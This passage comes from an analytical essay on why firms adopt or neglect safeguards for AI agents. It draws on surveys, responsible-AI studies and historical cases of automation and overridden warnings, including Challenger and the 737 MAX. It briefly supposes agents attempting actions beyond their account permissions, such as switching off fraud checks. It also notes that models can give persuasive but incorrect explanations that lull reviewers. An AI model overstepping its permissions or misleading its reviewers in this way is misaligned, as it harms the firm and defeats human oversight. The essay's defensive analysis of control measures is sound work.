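The gap could have several causes. Executives may know about contracts that technicians don't, or may count tools that the firm has bought but nobody has set up. Some of the executives may also work at better-equipped firms than the staff do, since the article does not say whether Ponemon compared people from the same firm. But the staff's answers are probably a better guide to how a firm would cope with an attack, because a response tool is of little use if the person on duty doesn't know it exists.

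Surveys of executives alone therefore probably overstate how many safeguards firms have in working order. If the Ponemon gap held elsewhere, executives would report almost twice as much adoption as their staff. Much of the evidence on agents comes from the IBM and Economist Enterprise surveys, which included only executives.

However, in the best-known results from those two surveys, executives admit that their control is weak. If they are overconfident, control could be even weaker than they admit. The sponsors' commercial interests create a bias in the opposite direction, toward overstating the weakness, and the surveys cannot show which bias is larger.

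Executives in the Ponemon survey were also more likely than staff to think that AI systems would in future be able to reason and make their own decisions to avoid misuse (56 per cent compared with 40 per cent). An executive who expects this has less reason to pay for outside limits on agents.

### What 161 studies found

The main academic source on whether firms adopt safeguards is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 studies that involved people working on AI in companies. The studies concern "responsible AI", a broad term that covers fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar aims.

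More than 120 of the studies reported that firms gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams were short of staff because managers assigned engineers to building models first. Product teams set the schedule, which sometimes left time for only a superficial bias check. Leaders often pushed back when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. Startups had even less time and money for this work than large companies.

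The three-quarters figure counts studies, so it does not show how many firms neglect responsible AI. Many of the studies interviewed specialists who would naturally like more resources. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. But researchers have heard the same complaint since 2019 from people in different roles at many companies, so it is unlikely to come only from a few disappointed specialists.

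Deng and colleagues also found progress. In studies from before 2023, fairness testing was usually improvised, often carried out by one motivated person or prompted by a public scandal. One earlier study found that some organisations told practitioners to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, regular testing and committees that oversee AI. Some leading firms require a product to meet a risk threshold before release, and some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation.

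The review identifies several factors that help practitioners win leaders' support for safeguards. Regulation is a powerful one, and it can help even before it takes effect, because firms prepare for rules they expect. Customer demand also helps. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it. Leaders are also more likely to support a safeguard that takes little effort, for example because it fits into a check the team already does.

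Many practitioners argue that safeguards protect profits and reputation in the long run. This argument can persuade leaders, but several studies warn that it encourages firms to choose whatever improves their image. An engineer who wants narrower permissions for an agent might do better to show that a large customer asks about them in its security questionnaire.

The review's evidence ends in August 2025, and most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications. A biased loan model mainly harms applicants, who may never find out, while an agent that breaks a checkout page costs the firm money within minutes. Managers therefore have a stronger selfish reason to prevent outages than bias, so critics of agents may get more support for safeguards against outages. But firms are also adopting agents faster than they adopted the models in most of these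 studies, which leaves less time to build safeguards.

### Practitioners who skip safeguards

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on a firm's systems. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and covered language models in general more than agents.

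The researchers found a wide gap between the safeguards that participants recommended and those they used:

- **Looking up documents before answering:** nearly all participants suggested connecting the model to reliable documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing it.
- **Further training on the organisation's own data:** participants often proposed this, and none had done it.
- **Private hosting:** almost all agreed that running models on their own premises would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models at work.

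Some had good reasons. Teams lacked the data, money or expertise to train a model, and one analyst called training one "disproportionate". Many also felt they could not wait. "The pressure to adopt is immense," said a security engineer whose team was still in the early stages of using the models.

The firms used safeguards that fitted their existing routines. Experienced colleagues checked the models' output, and teams kept each customer's data separate, as they already did with other systems. This supports Deng and colleagues' finding that safeguards spread more easily when they take little extra effort. It also suggests that a firm with good access controls for people will find it easier to control agents.

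Rules alone were not enough. The security chief of a firm with more than 150,000 employees said staff forwarded company data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. A manager at another organisation predicted that people would skip a review once because the tool had worked well so far, then skip it again until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

All of these are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers asked about safeguards partly by having people imagine an ideal system. People recommend more safeguards when they don't have to pay for them, so part of the gap between recommended and adopted safeguards exists because people described what they would like rather than what they planned to adopt.

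The second study gives more reason to doubt that managers alone are to blame. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology organisation that wanted to introduce responsible-AI practices everywhere. They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists.

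The governance team provided templates, step-by-step instructions, training and personal coaching, but data scientists mostly ignored them. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist filled in a template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and another team completed its templates after the work was done, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

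These practitioners had help, and nobody in the study forbade them to use it, but they saw the process as extra paperwork with little relevance to their work. A manager who funds a similar process for AI agents could reasonably complain that engineers won't use it.

Managers still had some influence, because data scientists treated these concerns as minor compared with client deadlines, and did the minimum when their managers asked them directly. They might have responded differently if a manager had moved a deadline. The study doesn't show that the neglected projects harmed anyone, so some data scientists may have been right that theirs carried little risk. It covers one organisation at a time before agents were common.

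To get practitioners' attention, Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write short stories about surprising and serious harms that a participant's own system might cause. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and they found more kinds of harm. The trial did not measure whether anyone later changed a system, but it suggests that engineers would take an agent's permissions more seriously after reading how their own service could fail than after receiving another checklist.

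### Why policy and practice drift apart

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation might keep a policy that it doesn't follow. They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules and structures because outsiders expect them and see them as signs of a well-run organisation. When one of these rules gets in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps the rule but lets staff work as they did before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers assume that everyone is acting in good faith and avoid close inspection, because it would reveal that staff don't follow the rule.

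The team that filled in its templates afterwards to satisfy clients is a clear example. The clients got their document and the team kept its schedule, but the system did not change. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because an executive may approve a policy on agents and never learn that engineers lack the time to follow it. That could also explain part of the gap in the Ponemon survey.

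Deng and colleagues say that earlier studies often found companies' AI principles decoupled from their technical teams, while recent studies describe firmer rules and internal audits. But they warn that the new roles and committees could become symbolic too. They cite Lauren Edelman's finding that American firms responded to anti-discrimination law by building compliance structures that could exist without real reform. The test is whether such a structure ever changes a decision. A review board that has approved every agent it has seen is probably symbolic, though it may have seen only agents that deserved approval.

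Safeguards are especially easy to neglect because firms can see their costs but not the losses they prevent. In the invented shop, the narrower account takes 160 hours of engineers' time, which costs $12,800 at $80 an hour, and the delay appears in the project plan. Suppose the broad account has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing an outage that costs $500,000. The expected loss is $25,000 a year, so the narrower account pays for itself in about six months.

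If 100 shops all skip the safeguard, about 86 of them will have had no such outage after three years. Each of those 86 will have saved $12,800 and can cite its own experience as proof that the warning was exaggerated. Together, the 100 shops will have saved $1.28 million but should expect about 15 outages, which would cost $7.5 million. A manager who looks at only one shop will usually conclude that skipping the safeguard was right.

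A firm will probably have no outage whether or not it gives its AI agent an account with narrower permissions, so a firm that does so cannot tell whether the restriction prevented one. The benefit is easier to see after an outage, which helps explain why Amazon tightened its reviews when it did.

Firms can make some of the benefit of safeguards visible earlier by recording each time an agent tries to do something its account does not allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend reviewing cases where a safeguard blocks an action. Many blocked actions would have been harmless, but a list that includes, for example, three attempts to switch off fraud checks is better evidence for a budget meeting than an engineer's general warning.

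### When should a firm reject a safeguard?

By the same arithmetic, the manager is sometimes right. If the yearly chance of an outage were 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the expected loss would be $2,500 a year and the narrower account would take about five years to pay for itself, by which time the shop might have replaced the whole service. Nobody knows the chance in advance, but an engineer who recommends a safeguard should be able to say roughly how likely and how costly a failure would have to be to justify it.

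Following all of the Five Eyes practices would be very expensive for a firm. Some, such as requiring an agent to prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, make sense for a power grid but would be excessive for an agent that sorts meeting notes. The agencies advise firms to match safeguards to the impact, likelihood and reversibility of an action, so a firm can leave out many of the practices. They do not estimate what each practice costs or how many failures it prevents.

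The evidence that some of the recommended safeguards work is also weak. The agencies concede that tools and standards for securing agents are immature, and that gaps in today's tests make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. Reid and colleagues write that researchers often disagree about how to address the failures of even a single agent, or how to measure their frequency. A firm could spend a lot on testing an agent and still learn little about how it will behave in production.

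Some safeguards could do harm by creating false confidence. The agencies recommend tools that reveal the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, and many of the security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations so that they could check a model's answers. But one engineer warned that a model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect". A reviewer who reads a convincing explanation may check less carefully than one who has only the answer. Detailed logs can also create false confidence. The agencies note that agents' logs are long and often repetitive, so a firm may record everything its agents do and still miss problems.

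The case for narrow permissions is much stronger than the case for explanations or constant human approval. Narrow permissions work even when reviewers are tired, their cost is mostly one-time, and a security team can test them by trying a forbidden action. A way to restore the previous state has similar advantages. A firm with a limited budget should probably pay for these two safeguards first and be more sceptical of those that depend on people reading a lot of text.

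Managers can also misuse this argument by calling a safeguard ineffective when their real objection is that it would delay the launch. A manager who drops human approval because people approve requests without checking them should restrict the agent's account permissions at the same time.

### Following a recommendation through to adoption

None of these surveys or studies tracks recommendations from when a practitioner makes them to when a firm adopts or rejects them. The surveys record what firms say they have at one moment, and the two close studies looked at what people did with safeguards in general. Deng and colleagues call for follow-up research on how findings translate into practice, but explain that difficulty getting access to companies is an obstacle. Their review includes one study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift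 towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this change in attitudes may or may not have changed any system.

A better study could cover every agent project that about ten firms propose over six months, including projects that never launch. Starting with proposals would capture the warnings that worked, which rarely become public. Researchers would read design reviews, security reviews and tickets, and record each recommended safeguard, its estimated cost, the rank of the person who suggested it and whether a manager had already promised a date. They would also interview engineers privately about safeguards they had considered and decided not to mention.

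The researchers would inspect the systems directly three months later and again at twelve months. They would check what the agent's account can do, whether anyone reads the logs and whether the rollout happened in stages. They would then classify each recommendation as working, partly working, adopted only on paper, rejected with a reason, or forgotten. Recommendations adopted only on paper would be a direct measure of decoupling, and separating rejected recommendations from forgotten ones would show whether managers consider safeguards and decline them or never decide.

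A study of moderate size would be enough. Suppose firms adopt 50 per cent of cheap safeguards and 30 per cent of expensive ones. Researchers would need about 93 recommendations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In practice they would need more, because firms tend to adopt or reject recommendations from the same team together.

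Showing that the safeguards prevent harm would be much harder, since serious outages are rare. Firms could offer teams engineers to build accounts with narrower permissions, and choose at random which teams get this help first. Researchers could then compare reverts, small incidents and repair time between teams with the new accounts and teams still waiting. Firms that agreed to all this would probably be more careful than most, so their adoption rates would overstate adoption at other firms.

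## What did earlier waves of automation show about managers and skilled workers?

Disputes over AI agents are too recent for anyone to know how they will end, but earlier disputes over automation ran for decades, and researchers studied some of them closely. Skilled workers were often right that a new system would depend on their knowledge, and managers who tried to do without that knowledge often got less from the machines than they had hoped. Much of the new technology still proved worthwhile, including some that workers had fought, although this could take years and a lot of reorganising.

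### The coal face

In older British coal mining, two or three men did the whole job on their own short stretch of the seam, from cutting and loading the coal to propping up the roof. They chose their own workmates. Mechanised longwall mining replaced these stretches with one long face, and managers split the work between three shifts. The first shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose, the second shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the conveyor forward.

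The best-known study of the change is *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951). Eric Trist was a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth had spent 18 years at the coal face. They talked at length with about 20 informants and found that the new method had broken up the small groups miners relied on. Men now suffered for the mistakes of a shift they never met, and they responded by blaming each other, staying away from work or doing the minimum. Trist and Bamforth concluded that a firm should design its machinery and its working groups together.

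The study had no comparison group, and a former miner may have remembered the old system too fondly. A later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, *Alternative Work Organizations*, did make a comparison, between two faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men rotated between tasks and shared one pay packet equally.

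| Measure | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Coal per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |

The composite face produced 51 per cent more coal per man, but its seam was thicker and its haulage worked better. Its advantage was about 22 per cent when each face's output was measured against what that face could have produced.

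Much of the difference came from pay. Management paid the cutters by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving coal that the next shift had to dig out. About a quarter of working time on the conventional face went on jobs that one group had made for another. A target for merged pull requests creates a similar problem, because the engineer who writes the code gets the credit while a colleague has to review it.

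The mine's managers had recommended the conventional face as a typical one, but when the researchers presented the results, managers at first dismissed them by calling that face a special case. Some supervisors also had a reason to dislike the better arrangement, because the composite team coordinated its own work. One of the three shift managers became unnecessary, and several junior supervisors felt that their jobs had vanished.

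Trist and colleagues admit that they compared only one face of each kind, and that the best conventional faces probably outperformed the worst composite ones. The composite team had also chosen its own members, who may have been better miners to begin with.

### Control of the machine tools

In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble studied how American factories automated the machines that cut metal parts. He interviewed engineers and read project records to learn why one method of automation had prevailed over another. He later expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984).

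In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and others developed record-playback, a method of automating machine tools. A skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. Numerical control, in which a programmer in an office turned the engineering drawing into coded instructions, prevailed over record-playback. Both methods could cut parts to within a thousandth of an inch, but record-playback left the machinist in charge of how to make the part.

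Noble argues that managers chose numerical control partly to take control of the work away from machine operators. After seeing record-playback demonstrated, one visitor asked for something that would "do what we say, not what we do". At a factory in Connecticut, Noble asked two managers why operators couldn't write simple programs themselves. They gave technical reasons, he answered each one, and eventually one admitted that they did not want operators to do it.

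But Noble also gives ordinary reasons for the choice. Record-playback could not make the most complicated aircraft parts, and numerical control promised larger savings on labour and on the fittings that hold and guide the work. The American military also spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and the air force paid to install more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its suppliers' factories.

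Britain offers a rough test of these explanations. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects in the mid-1950s to develop automatic controls for machine tools. The expected market did not appear, and the firms abandoned all the early projects. British managers presumably wanted control of their factories as much as American ones did, so the air force's money probably mattered more than the wish for control.

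Reviewers raised related objections to Noble's book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that the historian David Brody accused him of dogmatism and that the historian Merritt Roe Smith said Noble had neglected economic explanations. It also quotes a reviewer who expected the book to become a classic.

Noble was contributing to a wider argument about skill. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman claimed that managers use technology to separate planning work from doing it. He argued that managers who keep the planning for themselves can hire less skilled workers, who are cheaper and easier to control. Numerical control looked like a clear example of this.

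It largely did not work that way. Cutting tools wore down, metal castings varied and programs contained errors, so somebody who understood machining had to stand by to make corrections. Noble found that many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the machines, then quickly changed their minds. Operators also kept some control of the pace. They often turned the speed dial down to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate, and some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Other managers locked the dials, but then operators could not make the corrections needed to produce usable parts. Noble says Braverman wrongly assumed that managers got what they intended.

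B. Kuttner, the president of a machining-systems company in Michigan, wrote in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books that numerical control had never worked well, in Kuttner's experience, unless an experienced machinist was in charge of it. Kuttner also claimed that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where they gave machinists more to think about. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with survey figures showing that plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of the machines, but he agreed that Noble had overstated the threat to skill.

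Managers could also choose to share control. Noble compared a General Electric plant in Massachusetts with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, of about the same size and with the same types of machine. At General Electric, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, so a faulty program could stop a machine for the whole night. Operators at Kongsberg routinely edited programs, and one programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". Kongsberg had an unusually strong union, which had hired its own computer researchers. Noble's visits show that this arrangement could work, but not that it was cheaper.

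### The same scanner in two hospitals

In 1986 the sociologist Stephen Barley published a study of two Massachusetts hospitals that had started using the same type of CT scanner. He observed radiologists (the doctors who interpret scans) and technologists (who operate the machines) before the scanners arrived and for almost nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes his observations in detail.

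The hospital Barley called Suburban started CT scanning with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew the technology, and they soon solved problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists without CT experience began taking turns in the department. The technologists taught them discreetly to avoid embarrassing them. The radiologists grew anxious about their own ignorance, blamed the technologists for machine faults, and eventually retreated to their office. After that, the technologists made most routine decisions alone.

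At Urban, the doctors had experience with CT and all eight technologists were new to it. The doctors gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted themselves, and took over the controls. The technologists saw no logic they could learn from, so they kept asking what to do. The doctors concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn and supervised them more closely. Technologists gained more say only after the hospital moved the four the doctors considered weakest and brought in radiologists who knew less about the scanner.

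Barley concluded that the same machine could lead to different divisions of authority, depending on who knew what and how they treated each other. *Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010), the main challenge to this conclusion, reanalysed Barley's data under different statistical assumptions and found that the two hospitals' departments had not handed decisions to technologists at different rates. Barley's descriptions of daily conflict are still useful, but his contrast between the hospitals is less certain than its reputation suggests.

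Black and colleagues built a simulation from Barley's observations. In it, the benefits of a new technology arrived fastest when both groups had similar expertise in operating it. The simulation didn't test this in real hospitals, but it suggests a risk for firms that use agents. If senior engineers approve an agent's work while only their junior colleagues use the agent every day, the seniors may end up like Suburban's radiologists, with formal authority over something they don't understand.

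### Who gets to see the data?

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff interviewed and observed people at eight organisations, including paper-pulp mills, insurance offices and a bank. Some mill operators used to judge the pulp by touch and smell. After computerisation, they sat in a control room and had to infer what was happening in the plant from numbers on a screen. Alami and colleagues cite her finding that workers experienced the loss of their physical skill as a crisis of competence, and see a parallel in software.

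Zuboff distinguished two uses of a computer system. A firm "automates" when it uses the system to do a task with fewer or less skilled people. But the system also records what happens at each step, and a firm "informates" when its staff use this information to understand the work and improve it. A mill could use its new controls only to cut the number of operators, or it could also teach operators what the data meant and let them act on it.

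Many managers were reluctant to let operators see information about costs and output. Part of the managers' authority came from knowing things their staff did not, and an operator who had this information might question their decisions. Staff at a drug company talked freely in computer conferences but became guarded once managers began to scrutinise the discussions.

Zuboff's evidence is mainly what people told her and what she saw at organisations she chose herself, so it cannot show that firms that shared information made more money. But firms face the same choice with the logs of AI agents. Engineers can use the logs to find an agent's mistakes, or managers can use them to rank engineers by token use. Ranking encourages engineers to manipulate their token use, which would make the logs less useful for finding mistakes.

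### General Motors and NUMMI

General Motors (GM) spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, according to *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014). This was more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda at the time. The total includes the companies GM bought, so only part of it went to robots.

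In 1984 GM and Toyota opened a joint venture, NUMMI, at a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota ran the plant, but 85 per cent of the workers it hired had worked there under GM, and they kept the same union. Toyota did not turn the plant into a high-technology factory like GM's at Hamtramck, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons*.

John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer, compared the labour needed to build a car at four plants. Adler (1992) reproduces his figures in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*. The last column adjusts for factors such as car size, optional features and welding automation.

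| Plant | Hours per car | Hours after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| GM Fremont, before it closed | 43.1 | 29.1 |
| NUMMI | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Toyota Takaoka, Japan | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The adjustments remove almost half of the gap between Framingham and NUMMI, but Framingham still needed 11 more hours per car than NUMMI. Absenteeism at the Fremont plant fell from about 25 per cent under GM to 2.5 per cent under NUMMI. Adler gives Fremont's adjusted total as 48.5, but this is probably a misprint, because the two parts add up to 29.1.

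Workers at NUMMI followed detailed instructions for every movement, and everyone Adler spoke to agreed that they worked harder than before. But teams of workers wrote and revised the instructions, a job that had employed 82 industrial engineers under GM. NUMMI also promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at risk. When sales fell in 1987 and left it with 264 more workers than it needed, it moved the extra workers into training, improvement projects and preparations for a new model. The comptroller, Mark Hogan, said the promise was crucial because workers could suggest a more efficient method without endangering anyone's job.

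GM had much more trouble elsewhere. A senior executive ordered one manager to photograph every inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same, but the photographs could not show why workers there were willing to share what they knew. In 1984 GM told its workers that it wanted teamwork and joint problem-solving, but a leaked memo then suggested that the company planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. Helper and Henderson estimate that GM took more than two decades to adopt Toyota's methods consistently.

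Comparisons of hours per car have limits. A critic in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* objected to a similar comparison between NUMMI and a Volvo plant because car design, parts quality, capacity use and the plant's experience all affect the result. NUMMI used methods Toyota had refined for decades to build a car Toyota had designed for easy assembly. Krafcik's adjustments account for only some of these advantages.

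Larger studies had similar findings, however. Krafcik and Roos (1988), in *High Performance Manufacturing*, examined 54 plants in 15 countries and found that production management policy was the best predictor of differences in performance. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, used a survey of 70 plants to argue that advanced technology contributes more where workers have the skills and motivation to keep improving it. If so, a well-organised plant might gain more from a robot than GM did.

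### Automation that paid off

Shipping containers succeeded even though many workers opposed them. Dockworkers used to load cargo piece by piece, and they correctly expected containers to destroy most of this work. Containers also produced the savings that companies expected. In *The Box* (2006), Marc Levinson reports that loading loose cargo cost about $5.83 a ton in 1956, compared with about 16 cents a ton for the first American container voyage that year, by the shipping company's own estimate.

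In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the American west coast agreed to accept new machinery and give up old work rules. In return, employers paid $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The agreement gave existing workers a share of the gains but did not save dock work as an occupation.

Computerised machine tools also eventually made factories more efficient. In a 2007 paper, Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw studied American valve factories, which make many different metal parts in small batches. Factories that bought computerised equipment needed less time to prepare, run and inspect a job. They also began to require more technical and problem-solving skills from machine operators, the opposite of what Braverman's theory predicts.

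Office computers took longer to show a benefit. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later studied data on 527 large American firms for the years 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers brought the firms roughly the return expected of any investment. Over five to seven years, the contribution of computers to productivity was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the larger gains took time because firms had to change how they worked, for example by training people and giving them more responsibility.

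These are correlations, and well-managed firms may be better at both buying computers and reorganising. In a 2012 study of firms in Europe, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found stronger evidence that management matters. Workplaces there began to get more output from their computers after American multinationals took them over, but not after takeovers by other multinationals.

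Managers can fairly cite this history when someone judges agents by their first year. They can also use it to excuse almost any failure, because they can always say that the gains are still coming. A manager who makes this argument should be able to say what the firm is reorganising and when the results should appear.

### What carries over to AI agents?

Famous cases are not a random sample of automation projects. Scholars remember Barley's hospitals because they seemed to differ, and NUMMI because it embarrassed GM. They are unlikely to have written a book about a factory that installed a machine, retrained its staff and made a modest profit. The surveys of car plants and office computers are therefore better evidence of what usually happens. These surveys suggest that technology pays more when firms reorganise work around it, but not that managers fail whenever they overrule skilled workers.

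The lesson about costs applies well to AI agents. Noble noticed that departments with separate budgets hid the costs of new machines from each other, and that firms rarely checked whether a purchase had met its forecast. For the same reason, the manager in the invented shop could report a saving from agents while other departments paid for the failures.

Hogan's point about job security probably applies to AI agents too. An engineer who has found a better way to use an agent has little reason to share it if her manager might use it to cut her team. Employees at Meta who believed they were training their own replacements had the same reason to hold back. A firm cannot always promise to keep every job, but it should expect to learn less from its engineers if it announces layoffs first.

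Miners and car workers had unions, whereas software engineers have mostly relied on being unusually hard to replace. That lets an individual engineer refuse a bad job, but it doesn't produce an agreement like the dockworkers', and this leverage has weakened as technology companies lay people off. Unlike most machinists faced with numerical control, however, many engineers chose coding agents before their managers did, and they can often change how an agent works.

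The machines also differ. A numerical-control tape repeated the same movements every time, but a skilled operator still had to step in. An AI agent may take different steps each time it runs, so the ability to intervene probably matters more, at least until agents become much more reliable.

Agents also improve within months, while a machine tool could stay in a factory for decades. Over the five to seven years that computers took to show their full benefit, a firm might replace its AI models several times. Some of what its staff learn about one model's weaknesses will soon be out of date, and so will some of their objections. An engineer who says an agent writes poor code should test that claim again with each new model. But if she objects that the agent's account can switch off fraud checks, a better model does not fix the problem, because the account still has the same permissions.

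## What happened when warnings about automated systems were overridden?

Most of what outsiders know about warnings inside Amazon and Meta comes from leaks. Three older cases had official inquiries that could demand records and question witnesses, which makes it possible to trace a particular warning to the point where it stopped. Two of them, the Boeing 737 MAX and Australia's Robodebt scheme, concern automated systems. The third, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, involved a mechanical part, but it led to the best-known theory of how organisations come to accept danger.

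### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The afternoon before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joint too slowly.

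The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of the Thiokol engineers' warning. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

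Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. A senior manager asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

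When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, as theories of employee silence would predict. At five the next morning, Mulloy told the director of his NASA centre that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been resolved. The launch director and three other senior officials told the commission they had never heard about Thiokol's objections. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

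### Routine or pressure?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at NASA's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that NASA had planned more flights than it had the resources for. Many people took these findings to mean that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find the same thing, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But NASA's records led her to a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She summarises it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998).

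When the shuttle's boosters were unexpectedly damaged in flight, engineers treated the damage as a new risk, looked for a cause, fixed it and ran tests, then classified the remaining risk as acceptable. Most of the following flights came back without damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Over several years, engineers and managers together came to see damage as routine, though it would have alarmed them at the start. The shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, testified that the booster team did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to his attention.

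One way to test the two explanations is to compare decisions made under tight and relaxed schedules. If pressure was the main cause, managers should have overruled engineers mostly when a delay would have been expensive. If deviance had become normal, the engineers themselves should have approved flights despite known damage. Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly approved such flights, which supports her account of the years before 1986.

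Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's rules about what to report. Late that night, Mulloy phoned Aldrich to warn that bad weather at sea might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but he did not mention the O-rings. A manager hiding a known danger to protect the schedule would have had little reason to volunteer a different argument for delay, so Mulloy more likely believed that the O-ring question was settled. However, Aldrich testified that O-ring reviews the previous summer had bypassed his office, contrary to the documented reporting channels, so Vaughan's finding is open to dispute.

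The best evidence for pressure is Lund's testimony that he had to prove the launch was unsafe. NASA's managers demanded much stronger evidence for a delay than for a launch. Thiokol reversed its advice within half an hour of hearing their objections, which past routine alone does not explain.

Normalisation therefore explains why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years, while pressure helps explain why the engineers lost the argument that night. Vaughan agrees that pressure was critical, but argues that it changed what people thought was reasonable rather than making them take a risk they knew was unacceptable. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam damaged its wing, and investigators reached similar findings to those on Challenger. Different managers were in charge by then, which suggests that the problem did not depend on a few reckless people.

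### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was an update of an older aircraft. Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail, without a command from the pilots.

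MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. In October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

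The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several earlier occasions when Boeing could have changed course. Democratic staff wrote the report, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others.

| Year | Test result, proposal or concern | What happened |
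|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA |
| 2013 | An engineer proposed synthetic airspeed, a calculated figure for checking the measured speed | Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training |
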